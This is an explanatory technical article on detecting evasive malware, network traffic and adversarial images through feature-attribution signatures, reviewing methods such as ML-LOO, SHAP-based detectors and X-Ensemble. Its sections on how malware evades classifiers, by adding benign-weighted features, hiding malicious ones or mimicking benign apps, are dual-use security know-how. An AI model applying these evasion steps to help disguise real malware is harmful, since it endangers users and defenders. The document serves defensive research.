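# Detecting evasive malware and network traffic from feature attributions

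## What is an attribution signature, and what does the detector do with it?

A machine-learning malware detector is a statistical model trained on a large collection of labelled files to classify files as malicious or benign. Network intrusion detectors apply similar models to traffic. An attacker can evade such a model by altering a malicious file, or the traffic it produces, until the model labels it benign. One family of defences leaves the original model unchanged and adds a second model, called the second-stage detector. Software first assigns each input feature a number, called a feature attribution, that records how much the feature raised or lowered the original model's score for that input. The list of these numbers is the attribution signature. The second-stage detector uses the signature, or statistics computed from it, to estimate whether someone has manipulated the input.

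### Scores and evasive inputs

A feature extractor turns each file or network flow into a vector of numbers, x. The original model, or base classifier, computes a score f(x), and the operator treats the file or flow as malicious if its score is above a threshold. Anderson and Roth (2018) trained a model of 100 decision trees on *EMBER*, a public dataset of Windows program files, with scores from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.871, the model detected about 93% of the malware in the test set and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign files. At a lower threshold, it detected more than 98% of the malware but wrongly flagged nearly 1% of the benign files.

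*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example as an input x′ = x + δ for which f(x′) ≠ c, where c is the correct class and the change is small enough that ‖δ‖ < ε. The size of the change can be measured as the number of features changed, the Euclidean distance, or the largest change to any one feature. For images, the limit keeps the change invisible. Nobody inspects a malicious program by eye, so the main constraint there is that the modified program must still run and do its damage. The attacker wants malicious inputs to be labelled benign, so an evasive input is a malicious file or flow modified to get that label from the base classifier.

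### Three feature sets

For Android apps the standard representation comes from Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*. Their extractor reads an app's manifest (the file that declares what the app needs) and its disassembled code, and collects eight sets of strings:

- requested hardware
- requested permissions
- names of app components
- the system messages the app listens for
- calls to restricted functions
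- permissions the code actually uses
- calls to functions common in malware
- network addresses

Each distinct string becomes one dimension, with value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The dataset of 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples produced roughly 545,000 dimensions, nearly all of them zero for any one app. The base classifier is a linear support vector machine, so an app's score is the sum of the learned weights of the strings it contains. The classifier detected 94% of malware at a 1% false positive rate.

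EMBER vectors have a fixed length. The extractor parses a Windows file without running it and records general properties, header fields, imported and exported functions, and sections. It also records a histogram of byte values, a joint histogram of byte values and local entropy, and string statistics. The number of function and library names varies between files, so the code hashes them into a fixed number of slots (1,024 for imported functions), and unrelated names can share a slot. The first version had 2,351 dimensions. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) increased the count from the second version's 2,381 to 2,568, adding code-signing details and parser warnings, among other things. The older format remains in use: *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) relies on a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data.

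A network flow is the sequence of packets that two endpoints exchange in one conversation. Its features are summary statistics such as duration, packet and byte counts in each direction, gaps between packets, and protocol flags. The feature vectors are short compared with the other two, usually dozens of numbers. Datasets differ in which statistics they include.

### Changing the vector and changing the file

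Most attacks in this literature come from image recognition, and four names recur:

- The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step of fixed size in the direction that increases the model's error.
- Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of that kind while keeping the total change within the limit.
- DeepFool repeatedly approximates the model as linear and moves the input towards the decision boundary by a short Euclidean distance.
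- The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that trades the size of the change against the wrong answer, with a setting for how confident that wrong answer should be.

All four need gradients. If a model's gradients aren't available, an attacker can train a substitute model and attack that instead. The attack often works on the original model too.

These feature-space attacks output a vector of feature values, which may not match any working program or real flow. EMBER's code scales the byte histogram so that its 256 entries sum to one, so no file can match a vector in which an attack has raised one entry and left the other 255 unchanged. Real edits also change several features together. For example, appending text to a program changes its size, both histograms and the string statistics.

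Drebin's binary features narrow the gap but do not close it. *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for SecML, a Python library that tests the security of learned models, restricts its attack to adding features because removing one can break the malicious function, whereas an extra permission in the manifest does not harm existing code. The tutorial attacked ten malicious apps, and half of them passed as benign with fewer than ten added features. However, the attack only edits feature vectors and does not build installable apps.

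### How to compute an attribution

Leave-one-out (LOO) is the simplest method. It masks one feature, usually by setting it to zero, and records the change in the score:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i masked)

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied this to images, taking f as the probability of the class the model chose. The method requires one extra run of the model per feature.

Gradient methods measure how fast the score changes as feature i changes, ∂f/∂xᵢ, and often multiply the result by xᵢ. For a linear model that product is the weight times the feature value, and SecML applies this method to its Android classifier. In one malicious app, the largest contributions came from a call that reads the network operator (15% of the total magnitude) and the permission to send text messages (13%). The top ten features accounted for about two thirds of the total. In a benign app, the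 top ten accounted for about half, and nearly all of them pushed the score towards benign.

Plain gradients can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the input:

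φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′). Neither version suits EMBER's decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has zero gradient almost everywhere.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the score as the payoff. With M features, and f(S) for the expected score when only the features in the set S are known, the attribution is

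φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In this formula, feature i's attribution is the change in the score when feature i is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average score. Calculating them exactly with the formula requires evaluating every subset of features, so in practice SHAP methods estimate them or exploit the structure of the model.

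LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model g around one input. It generates masked variants, scores them with f, gives the variants closest to the original the most weight, and chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here L is the weighted squared error, π is the weighting, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. When g is linear, its coefficients are the attributions.

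The methods give different attributions even for a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the score is 1. Integrated gradients assign all of it to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally. LOO gives each feature 1, because masking either one drops the score to zero, so its attributions sum to 2. A second-stage detector trained on signatures from one method therefore cannot be used on signatures from another.

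Attribution methods also differ in stability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on a neural network that ranks intrusion alerts. Among inputs within a distance of 0.1 of each other, the largest change in the attributions averaged 0.36 for LIME and 0.0008 for DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with its value on a reference input. Some of the variation in a LIME signature therefore probably comes from LIME itself.

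### SHAP algorithms and the background set

Three algorithms from the open-source SHAP library recur in the detection papers, and they make different demands on the base classifier.

| Algorithm | What it needs from the model | Background set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | a function that returns scores | required | estimate from sampled maskings |
| TreeSHAP | the decision trees themselves | required in one of two modes | exact for the chosen mode |
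| DeepExplainer | a differentiable TensorFlow or PyTorch network | required | approximation |

KernelSHAP is LIME's regression, weighted so that the coefficients are Shapley values. At the default setting it evaluates the model 2M + 2,048 times per explanation, where M is the number of features, or 6,810 times for a 2,381-feature EMBER vector. Since version 0.47.0 it also keeps only ten features by default, so a signature computed with the defaults would have at most ten non-zero entries.

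*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presented TreeSHAP, the exact method for trees. TreeSHAP uses a background set in "interventional" mode and the number of training examples that went down each branch in "path-dependent" mode. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, while path-dependent values depend on how the trees are built. Two models with identical scores can therefore produce different path-dependent signatures. DeepExplainer adapts DeepLIFT, and the SHAP documentation recommends giving it 100 to 1,000 background samples.

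The background set defines what an absent feature means. Few models accept an input with missing features, so the algorithm fills in each one with values from the background set and averages the model's scores. For a linear model with independent features, the attribution is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the background). Suppose permission to send text messages has weight 2. If 5% of the background apps request it, an app that requests it gets an attribution of 1.9 and an app that does not gets −0.1. If the background is malware and half the samples request it, the same two apps get 1 and −1. An all-zero background gives 2 and 0, which keeps Drebin signatures sparse. Because changing the background changes the attributions even when the base classifier stays the same, whoever runs the detector has to choose the background before training the detector and keep using the same one.

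### One file through the pipeline

In a hypothetical case, the base classifier scores a password-stealing program at 0.97. Its author then appends text and resources copied from a popular installer, and the score falls to 0.40. That is under the threshold of 0.871, so without a second stage the detector would let the file through.

TreeSHAP now explains the score. For this type of model it works in log-odds by default, where 0.40 corresponds to about −0.4. If the background average is 0.2 in log-odds, the 2,381 attributions must sum to −0.6. They might consist of +5.1 from imports and section properties and −5.7 from strings and byte counts. An ordinary installer might reach the same total through much smaller positive and negative attributions, and the second-stage detector has to detect that kind of difference. It takes the signature as input and returns its own score. If that score is,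 say, 0.93 and the threshold is 0.80, it flags the file. The operator can then block the file or send it to an analyst. Blocking is quicker, but a false alarm then stops a legitimate program.

The signature can be a summary of the attributions rather than the raw list. In their basic version, Yang and colleagues use only the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the attributions. Fidel and colleagues instead compute SHAP values for the 64 neurons of a late layer of an image classifier, once for each of ten classes, and pass all 640 numbers to a small neural network.

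Detectors also differ in their training data. Fidel and colleagues train on labelled clean and adversarial signatures, so they must first run many attacks on the base classifier to collect the adversarial ones. Other detectors learn only from clean inputs and flag whatever lies far from them. For example, a detector can use a threshold on the interquartile range, set so that 5% of clean inputs exceed it. A detector trained on labelled attacks learns what manipulation looks like, but only for the attacks in its training data. Training only on clean data requires no assumptions about the attack, but the resulting detector cannot distinguish a manipulated file from a legitimate but rare one.

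### Measuring the second stage

Suppose a test contains 1,000 evasive inputs and 1,000 unmanipulated ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 900 | 100 |
| Unmanipulated | 50 | 950 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of evasive inputs flagged, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of unmanipulated inputs flagged, here 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 900 of 950, or about 95%. This precision assumes equal numbers of evasive and unmanipulated inputs, and it falls as evasive inputs become rarer.

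All three depend on the threshold, unlike the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen evasive input gets a higher second-stage score than a randomly chosen unmanipulated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still perform poorly when benign files far outnumber malicious ones. Joyce and colleagues tested an ordinary base classifier on 303,000 benign files and 6,315 malicious ones that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had initially missed. The AUC was 0.954, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when there are many false alarms relative to correct detections, was only 0.572. Reports of a second-stage detector's AUC should therefore also give its detection rate at a stated, low false alarm rate.

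## Why would an evasive input have an unusual attribution profile?

An attack such as PGD or Carlini-Wagner searches for a small change to the input that produces a wrong verdict, but it does not constrain the explanation. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows this for images. At each step, a gradient attack changes every pixel in proportion to the gradient of the target class's score, so the pixels that matter most to the classifier tend to change most. A projection step then keeps the new image close to the original, but does not do the same for its gradients. When Wang and colleagues erased the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients, the success rate of three attacks fell from 100% to about 65%, so those pixels account for some of the attack's effect, but not most of it.

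This makes it plausible that the attributions change, but a second-stage detector also needs the change to follow a pattern that clean inputs rarely show. There are three arguments for such a pattern. The first is that evasive inputs lie near the decision boundary, where attributions spread out. The second is that attacks alter fragile features and leave robust ones unchanged. The third is that attackers add benign-looking features to malware, and these cancel the malicious ones.

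### Unstable regions near the boundary

Yang and colleagues found that the LOO attributions of attacked images were more dispersed than those of clean images. They conjecture that attacks push images into an "unstable region on the decision surface". Many attacks stop soon after the label changes, leaving the image where the classifier is almost undecided. Masking a single pixel can then change the score a lot.

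Part of this effect arises because Yang and colleagues measure attributions as changes in probability, and the same change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 0.5. Suppose that masking a pixel lowers the log-odds by 0.2. A probability of 0.5 then falls by about 0.05, but one of 0.99 falls by only about 0.002, so the pixel's attribution is more than twenty times larger near the decision boundary. The same happens for any clean input that the base classifier is unsure about. This part of the effect disappears on a log-odds scale, which TreeSHAP uses by default.

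Whether an evasive input's profile looks unusual also depends on the attribution method. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainability in security analytics, tested dispersion on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With integrated gradients, dispersion showed no statistically significant difference between clean and adversarial images. In other tests, dispersion could expose adversarial images, but only with a measure and threshold chosen for each dataset.

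Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, start from nearly the opposite hypothesis, which is that an adversarial image owes its wrong label to a few pixels with very high attributions. They ranked pixels by integrated gradients, masked the top 0.4% and checked whether the label changed. These are their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

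| Images | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| FGSM, three strengths | 71–76% |
| PGD | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% |
| Visible adversarial patches | 98% to more than 99% |

Concentration clearly explains the patch result, because most of the high-attribution pixels lie inside the patch. The other rows fit the boundary argument at least as well as they fit concentration. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, so they tend to leave an image just past the boundary, and those images changed label most often. FGSM and PGD can go further into the wrong class. This reading is tentative, though, because on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner images changed label least often. The test would also flag a third of legitimate images, as the clean row shows, which is a problem for using it as a detector.

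Spread and concentration can both occur in one image. The interquartile range excludes the top and bottom quarters of the attributions, so a few extreme pixels barely affect it. A detector that uses only the interquartile range could therefore miss the pixels that Jha and colleagues mask.

The boundary argument fails when the attacker pushes the input well past the decision boundary, using a higher confidence setting in Carlini-Wagner or a larger limit in PGD. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the interquartile range of the output's attributions detects high-confidence examples poorly, so they also compute attributions for neurons in the middle layers. They reason that an image which still looks like its original but gets a confident wrong label must shift from one class to the other gradually through the network, so some middle layers should still show uncertainty. This method requires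 a deep network, so it can't be applied to Drebin's linear model or EMBER's decision trees, which have no middle layers.

### Robust and fragile features

Fidel and colleagues take their argument from Ilyas and colleagues, who divide the features a classifier learns into robust and non-robust. Robust features, such as a car's wheels and windows, are predictive and hard to alter with a small change to the image. Non-robust features are also predictive, but they are faint patterns that people don't notice and that a small change can reverse. An attack limited to small changes can therefore alter the non-robust features but not the robust ones. The classifier then has some evidence for each class, so its attributions look typical of neither.

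Fidel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car that PGD altered until the classifier classified it as a cat. Five neurons stood out in the SHAP signatures of clean cars. After the attack, two of them still stood out, and part of a pattern common to clean cats had appeared. Fidel and colleagues interpret those two neurons as robust car features and the other three as fragile, but they call this speculation. The example cannot test the argument, because the only evidence that a neuron is robust is that it still stood out after the attack. A two-dimensional map of many signatures gives better support. Clean images formed ten clusters, one per class, and adversarial images formed a separate cluster. The map shows that adversarial signatures differ from clean ones, but not that robust features are the reason.

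For malware, a robust feature is one that the attacker can't change without breaking the program. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to Drebin's features. An attacker can't remove the permissions that the malicious code uses or the system messages that trigger the app. Adding features is much easier, even in the code, where an attacker can put a network address in a function that never runs.

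The attacker can hide some features with encryption, for example by encrypting a network address and decrypting it when the app runs, or by encrypting the code that makes a suspicious call. But the decryption code may contain suspicious calls of its own, and a mistake can stop the app from working. An app that commits text-message fraud will therefore usually still request permission to send messages after the attacker modifies it. That permission still pushes the score towards malicious, so the attacker has to outweigh it with features that push the score towards benign.

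### Cancellation in a linear model

This outweighing is easy to follow in Drebin's linear model, where an app's score is the sum of its strings' weights plus a constant called the bias. The model classifies an app as malicious if its score is positive. With an all-zero background, each string's attribution is its weight.

In an illustrative example, a malicious app has four features with weights of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the bias is −1.0, so the score is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. The attacker adds three features that each weigh −0.8. The score falls to −0.2, and the base classifier classifies the app as benign. The four malicious features remain, with the same attributions, so the sum of the absolute attributions rises from 3.2 to 5.6.

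When an attacker only adds features, this rise always equals the fall in the score, because each added feature with weight −v lowers the score by v and raises the total by v. To bring a score of 2.2 below zero, the attacker has to add more than 2.2 to the total, whichever features they choose. But for malware that scores only 0.1, the attacker needs to add only slightly more than 0.1, so its signature hardly changes.

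On the score scale, a more confident evasion makes the conflict larger. With six added features instead of three, the score is −2.6 and the total is 8.0. The boundary argument implies the opposite, and that holds on the probability scale. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, masking one added feature changes the probability by about 0.20 in the app with three additions, but by only 0.07 in the app with six. A confident evasion therefore gives a stronger signal to a detector that uses score attributions, but a weaker one to a detector that uses LOO probabilities.

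Attacks on Drebin can need even fewer changes than this example. When Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the model, changing two features per app was enough to cut malware detection to 60%. The largest weight in the standard model averaged about 2.5, so a single addition could offset the whole score of 2.2. "Benign-looking" here means only that a feature's weight is negative. For example, the feature this attack added most often was a call that reads the body of a text message.

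The argument also depends on the added features appearing in the explanation as evidence for the benign verdict. Amich and Eshete (2021) tested this in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*. They added features to malicious Windows programs step by step until the classifier labelled them benign, then explained the result with LIME. They counted the samples in which most of the added features pushed towards benign, and measured the share of added features that pushed towards malicious instead.

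| Features | Models | Samples where most changes pushed towards benign | Changes that pushed towards malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | boosted trees, neural network | 95–97% | 5–7% |
| Behaviour recorded in a sandbox | five models | 33–67% | 33–61% |

The EMBER result supports the cancellation argument, at least for feature-space attacks. On the sandbox features, which record behavior such as function calls and loaded libraries, the signature would often be harder to identify. Part of the difference may come from the attack, which used no knowledge of the model and so made many useless changes. An attacker who knows the weights would add only features that help the malware evade detection. Amich and Eshete note that LIME's instability may also explain some of the difference.

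### A legitimate app with the same conflict

A legitimate app that backs up text messages has to read messages and use the network, so it shares three of the malicious app's features, with weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. It also has three features common in ordinary apps, with weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.5. With the same bias, its score is −0.5, so the model correctly classifies it as benign. The absolute values of its contributions total 4.5. These numbers are also illustrative.

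| App | Positive contributions | Negative contributions | Score | Total ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 3.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Malware with three added features | 3.2 | −2.4 | −0.2 | 5.6 |
| Legitimate SMS backup app | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

A threshold of 5 on the total would separate the evasive app from the backup app, but only because the backup app is small. If it had two more features, weighing 0.6 and −0.6, its total would be 5.7 and its score would stay the same. Measuring how completely the two sides cancel does not help either, since negative contributions offset 75% of the positive ones in the evasive app and 80% in the backup app. A detector could still tell the apps apart, but it would need information beyond the conflict in the evidence, such as which features tend to occur together. For example, a permission might look odd in an app whose code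 never uses it.

Real apps show the same kind of conflict. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) examines how a random forest and a linear model classified an unmodified benign app that can send text messages. The forest, which averages many decision trees, correctly classified it as benign. Its explanation was computed from a second model trained to imitate it. In that explanation, the permission to send messages made up 26% of the total relevance and pushed towards malicious, while two ordinary features, a launcher entry and the permission to read contacts, pushed towards benign with 18% and 10%. The linear model gave those three features the same signs but wrongly classified the app as malicious.

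Unmodified malware can also have mixed explanations, unlike the four-feature app in the example. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten most influential features, under a nonlinear model, of a fake installer that nobody had tried to disguise. Four of them, including the permission to receive text messages, pushed towards benign. The rise from 3.2 to 5.6 in the example therefore overstates how consistent the attributions are before an attack, and a detector has to find conflict beyond what was already there.

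### Attacks that leave less conflict

The total rises only if the attacker adds features. Suppose instead that the attacker hides the features that weigh 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. Only the 0.7 remains, so the score is −0.3 and the total falls from 3.2 to 0.7. The base classifier now classifies the app as benign, and its signature contains no opposing contributions. A detector that looks for large opposing contributions would not flag it, because it looks like an unusually simple app.

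Removing features is harder than adding them, but the design of the base classifier can make removal the better option. Demontis and colleagues trained a version of Drebin's model that limits the size of every weight, so that no single feature can decide the verdict. Its malicious features had larger weights than its benign ones, and the simulated attacker tended to remove features instead of adding them. It most often removed a call, found in 46% of malware, that reads the network operator. Hardening the base classifier may therefore weaken the signal that the second-stage detector relies on.

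Commercial obfuscation tools also remove features. Demontis and colleagues ran malware through DexGuard, whose strongest setting hid many of the features that Drebin extracts from code but left the manifest mostly intact. With this obfuscation alone, the base classifier still detected at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. Legitimate developers buy DexGuard to protect their apps from reverse engineering, so missing code features are weak evidence of an attack.

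An attacker can also add so many features that the app's feature vector resembles a benign app's. In the mimicry attack that Demontis and colleagues simulate, the attacker does not know the model's weights and copies features that are common in benign apps. After many changes, the malware's vectors were nearly the same as benign ones. No attribution method can help at that point, because two apps with the same vector get the same signature, apart from any random sampling in the method. In practice, though, so many changes may break the app or leave other traces.

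### When clean explanations already vary

The clusters that Fidel and colleagues found depend on each class having a typical explanation. This is a reasonable assumption for pictures of cats, but it may not hold for the benign class in malware detection, which contains games, banking apps, keyboards and backup tools that have little in common except that they are not malicious.

Rare features make this worse. Melis and colleagues (2018) point out that a feature can be influential even if few apps contain it. For the benign app described above, the linear model's ten most influential features included two web addresses that each occur in about 1% of benign apps. In a malicious app that monitors text messages, three component names contributed almost 10% each, although only 0.04% of malware contains them. Two apps with the same correct label can therefore have signatures with few large entries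 in common.

A detector trained only on clean signatures must either accept all this variety, which makes it easier for an evasive app to pass, or raise false alarms on some of it. Training on labelled attacks helps only if the signature captures some difference between manipulated apps and unusual legitimate ones.

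## How are detectors trained on labelled adversarial examples, and how well did the first ones work?

Researchers built the first of these detectors for image classifiers, which they could attack automatically to collect large numbers of labelled adversarial images. Their detection rates depend heavily on which attacks were used to generate the training images and on how many false alarms the researchers accepted.

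### Gradients as a second image

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) built an early detector of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*. They computed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel, which gives a map the same size as the image. They then stacked the map on the image, like extra colour channels, and trained a convolutional network (the standard neural network for images) to label each stack as clean or adversarial. To fool this detector, an attacker has to produce an image that matches its own gradient map.

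On CIFAR-10 the network detected 91–98% of attacked images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 2–9% of clean ones. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes it detected 84–94%, with 7–11% false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack, and weak attacks made better training data than strong ones. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the weakest FGSM images was right 91% of the time on the strongest, while one trained on the strongest was right only 58% of the time on the weakest, little better than guessing.

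### ML-LOO: from one score to many neurons

Yang and colleagues' basic detector applies a threshold to the interquartile range of an image's LOO attributions. They also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation as measures of spread. All three measures separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the interquartile range gave the largest AUC on each of the three attacks they compared. Attributions from integrated gradients worked less well than those from LOO.

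LOO is slow on images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so one signature takes 3,072 extra runs of the classifier. *Segmentation Fault* (2021) calls the method simple and effective, but says its computation and memory demands are too large to ignore. It proposes a less demanding version based on segmentation.

Because the basic detector misses high-confidence adversarial images, the full method, ML-LOO (multi-layer LOO), adds attributions for neurons in the middle layers. For a neuron n with output fₙ(x), the attribution of pixel i is

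φₙ(x)ᵢ = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x with pixel i masked)

These attributions need no further runs, because every masked copy of the image already passes through all the layers. ML-LOO takes the interquartile range of each neuron's attributions. Some neurons have much larger outputs than others, so their ranges are not directly comparable. A logistic regression therefore learns a weight wₙ for each neuron from labelled clean and adversarial images, and computes

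p(adversarial) = σ(b + Σₙ wₙ × IQR(φₙ(x)))

where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. The result is a small detector, with one input per neuron and one learned weight for each.

### Detection of attacks that were in the training data

For each attack, Yang and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial images from test images that the base classifier had labelled correctly. They trained detectors on 1,000 of these and their originals, and tested on the other 1,000 pairs. The base classifiers were a small convolutional network for MNIST and two larger networks, ResNet and DenseNet, for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

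The JSMA attack changes few pixels but can change each one a lot. The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients or scores.

The comparison included three detectors that examine the outputs of neurons, not attributions:

- LID estimates how many dimensions the data occupy in the neighbourhood of the input.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the input lies from the typical pattern of each class, allowing for the spread of that class.
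- KD+BU combines an estimate of how common similar inputs are with the uncertainty of the network's prediction.

The following are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images. For each attack, the rival is whichever of the three did best.

| Attack | ResNet: ML-LOO | ResNet: best rival | DenseNet: ML-LOO | DenseNet: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 86% | 57% (Mahalanobis) | 33% | 48% (Mahalanobis) |
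| PGD | 96% | 54% (KD+BU) | 99% | 69% (KD+BU) |
| FGSM | 82% | 29% (LID) | 99% | 17% (KD+BU) |
| JSMA | 46% | 49% (LID) | 12% | 41% (Mahalanobis) |
| DeepFool | 89% | 60% (Mahalanobis) | 24% | 51% (Mahalanobis) |
| Boundary | 92% | 64% (LID) | 31% | 62% (Mahalanobis) |

ML-LOO was clearly better on ResNet, except against JSMA. On DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector beat it on four of the six attacks. ML-LOO's AUC on those four was still between 0.964 and 0.980, but it detected only 12–33% of the images at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 10% false alarm rate, it detected 96–98%. The paper's summary claim that ML-LOO detects over 95% of the examples from most attacks is based on the 10% rate.

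Results on the other datasets were also mixed. On MNIST, ML-LOO detected at least 98% of the images from every attack at a 1% false alarm rate. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet, it detected 94% of PGD images and 99% of FGSM images, but only 33–49% of images from the other four attacks.

The false alarm rates also have limits. With 1,000 clean test images, a 1% rate is ten false alarms, so the test gives little information about rates well below 1%. The test also excluded clean images that the base classifier had mislabelled, which are the ones most likely to have an unusual signature.

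### Varying the attacker's confidence

Yang and colleagues tested how the attack's confidence setting affects detection. They trained ML-LOO on CIFAR-10 images from Carlini-Wagner attacks with confidence settings from 1 to 29, then tested it at 0, at 50, and on the original mixture. They did the same with PGD, varying the limit on the change to each pixel.

| Test images | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
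|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 12% | 21% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed | 25% | 42% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 87% | 94% |
| PGD, low confidence | 9% | 23% |
| PGD, mixed | 60% | 77% |
| PGD, high confidence | 89% | 98% |

ML-LOO did better than all three rival detectors on the mixtures. The best rival detected 17% of the mixed Carlini-Wagner images at a 5% false alarm rate. With the extra layers, ML-LOO also detected most of the high-confidence images, which the layers were added to catch.

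But ML-LOO now missed most of the low-confidence images. The Carlini-Wagner images in the earlier experiment were probably low-confidence too, because KD+BU had exactly the same results on both sets. If so, ML-LOO's detection rate on the same kind of image fell from 98% to 21%, at 5% false alarms, when its training images came from the same algorithm with a different confidence setting. The low-confidence images still lie near the decision boundary, where attributions should be dispersed. ML-LOO probably missed them because its logistic regression gave most of the weight to neurons that respond to confident attacks.

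### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues passed the whole list of attributions to a detector, a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons. They used DeepExplainer to compute the attributions for the penultimate layer of the base classifier, because they took its neurons to represent high-level features of the image. The list, or signature, has 640 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 1,280 for MNIST, since the MNIST classifier has 128 neurons in that layer instead of 64.

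Their program built the training data by repeatedly and randomly picking a clean image, an attack, a distance measure, the attack's settings and a target class. It kept the altered image only if the classifier assigned it to the target class. For CIFAR-10, this produced a training set of 10,134 adversarial and 19,463 clean images, and a test set of 7,995 adversarial and 9,339 clean images. The MNIST set was larger, with 26,500 adversarial images for training and 9,679 for testing.

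Fidel and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. They report high detection rates for most attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. They did not test any rival detector on the same images, so their results cannot be ranked against ML-LOO's.

Keeping only successful attacks is reasonable, since a failed one does no harm, but the AUC then covers only images that fooled the classifier, not everything an attacker might submit. The clean images in the detector's test set are probably also limited to those the classifier labelled correctly, as in the ML-LOO experiments. The base classifier was right on 93.39% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 9,339, which is exactly the number of clean images in that set.

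Saito and Wang (2020) reported higher figures in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*. They computed a SHAP version of integrated gradients for 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs and held out a fifth for testing. A logistic regression on the pixel attributions was right about 99% of the time, and a random forest more than 99.8%. All the attacks were versions of the Basic Iterative Method, which is nearly the same as PGD, at a single strength. They did not test the detectors on any attack that was missing from training.

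Saito and Wang also found that clean images had larger absolute attributions than attacked ones, while Yang and colleagues found that attacked images had more dispersed attributions. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different attribution methods, classifiers and attacks. But they show that a rule such as "flag large attributions" may work for one method and fail for another.

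### X-Ensemble

X-Ensemble, a system by Wang and colleagues, computes four attribution maps of the image for the predicted class: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation (which drops negative signals on the way back through the network) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which divides the score among neurons, layer by layer, down to the pixels). Each map goes to its own convolutional network, and the image itself goes to a fifth. Each network estimates whether the image is clean, comes from an attack that limits the Euclidean distance from the original image, or comes from one that limits the largest change to any pixel. A random forest combines the five outputs into a final decision. Attackers cannot follow the gradient of a random forest, so the detector is harder to attack directly.

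The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 when the training data included every attack. DDN is another attack that minimises Euclidean distance. For the last two columns, the attacker used a substitute model, and the test included only images that also fooled the protected classifier.

| Attack | X-Ensemble | Image-only network | X-Ensemble, substitute model | Image-only network, substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
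| FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
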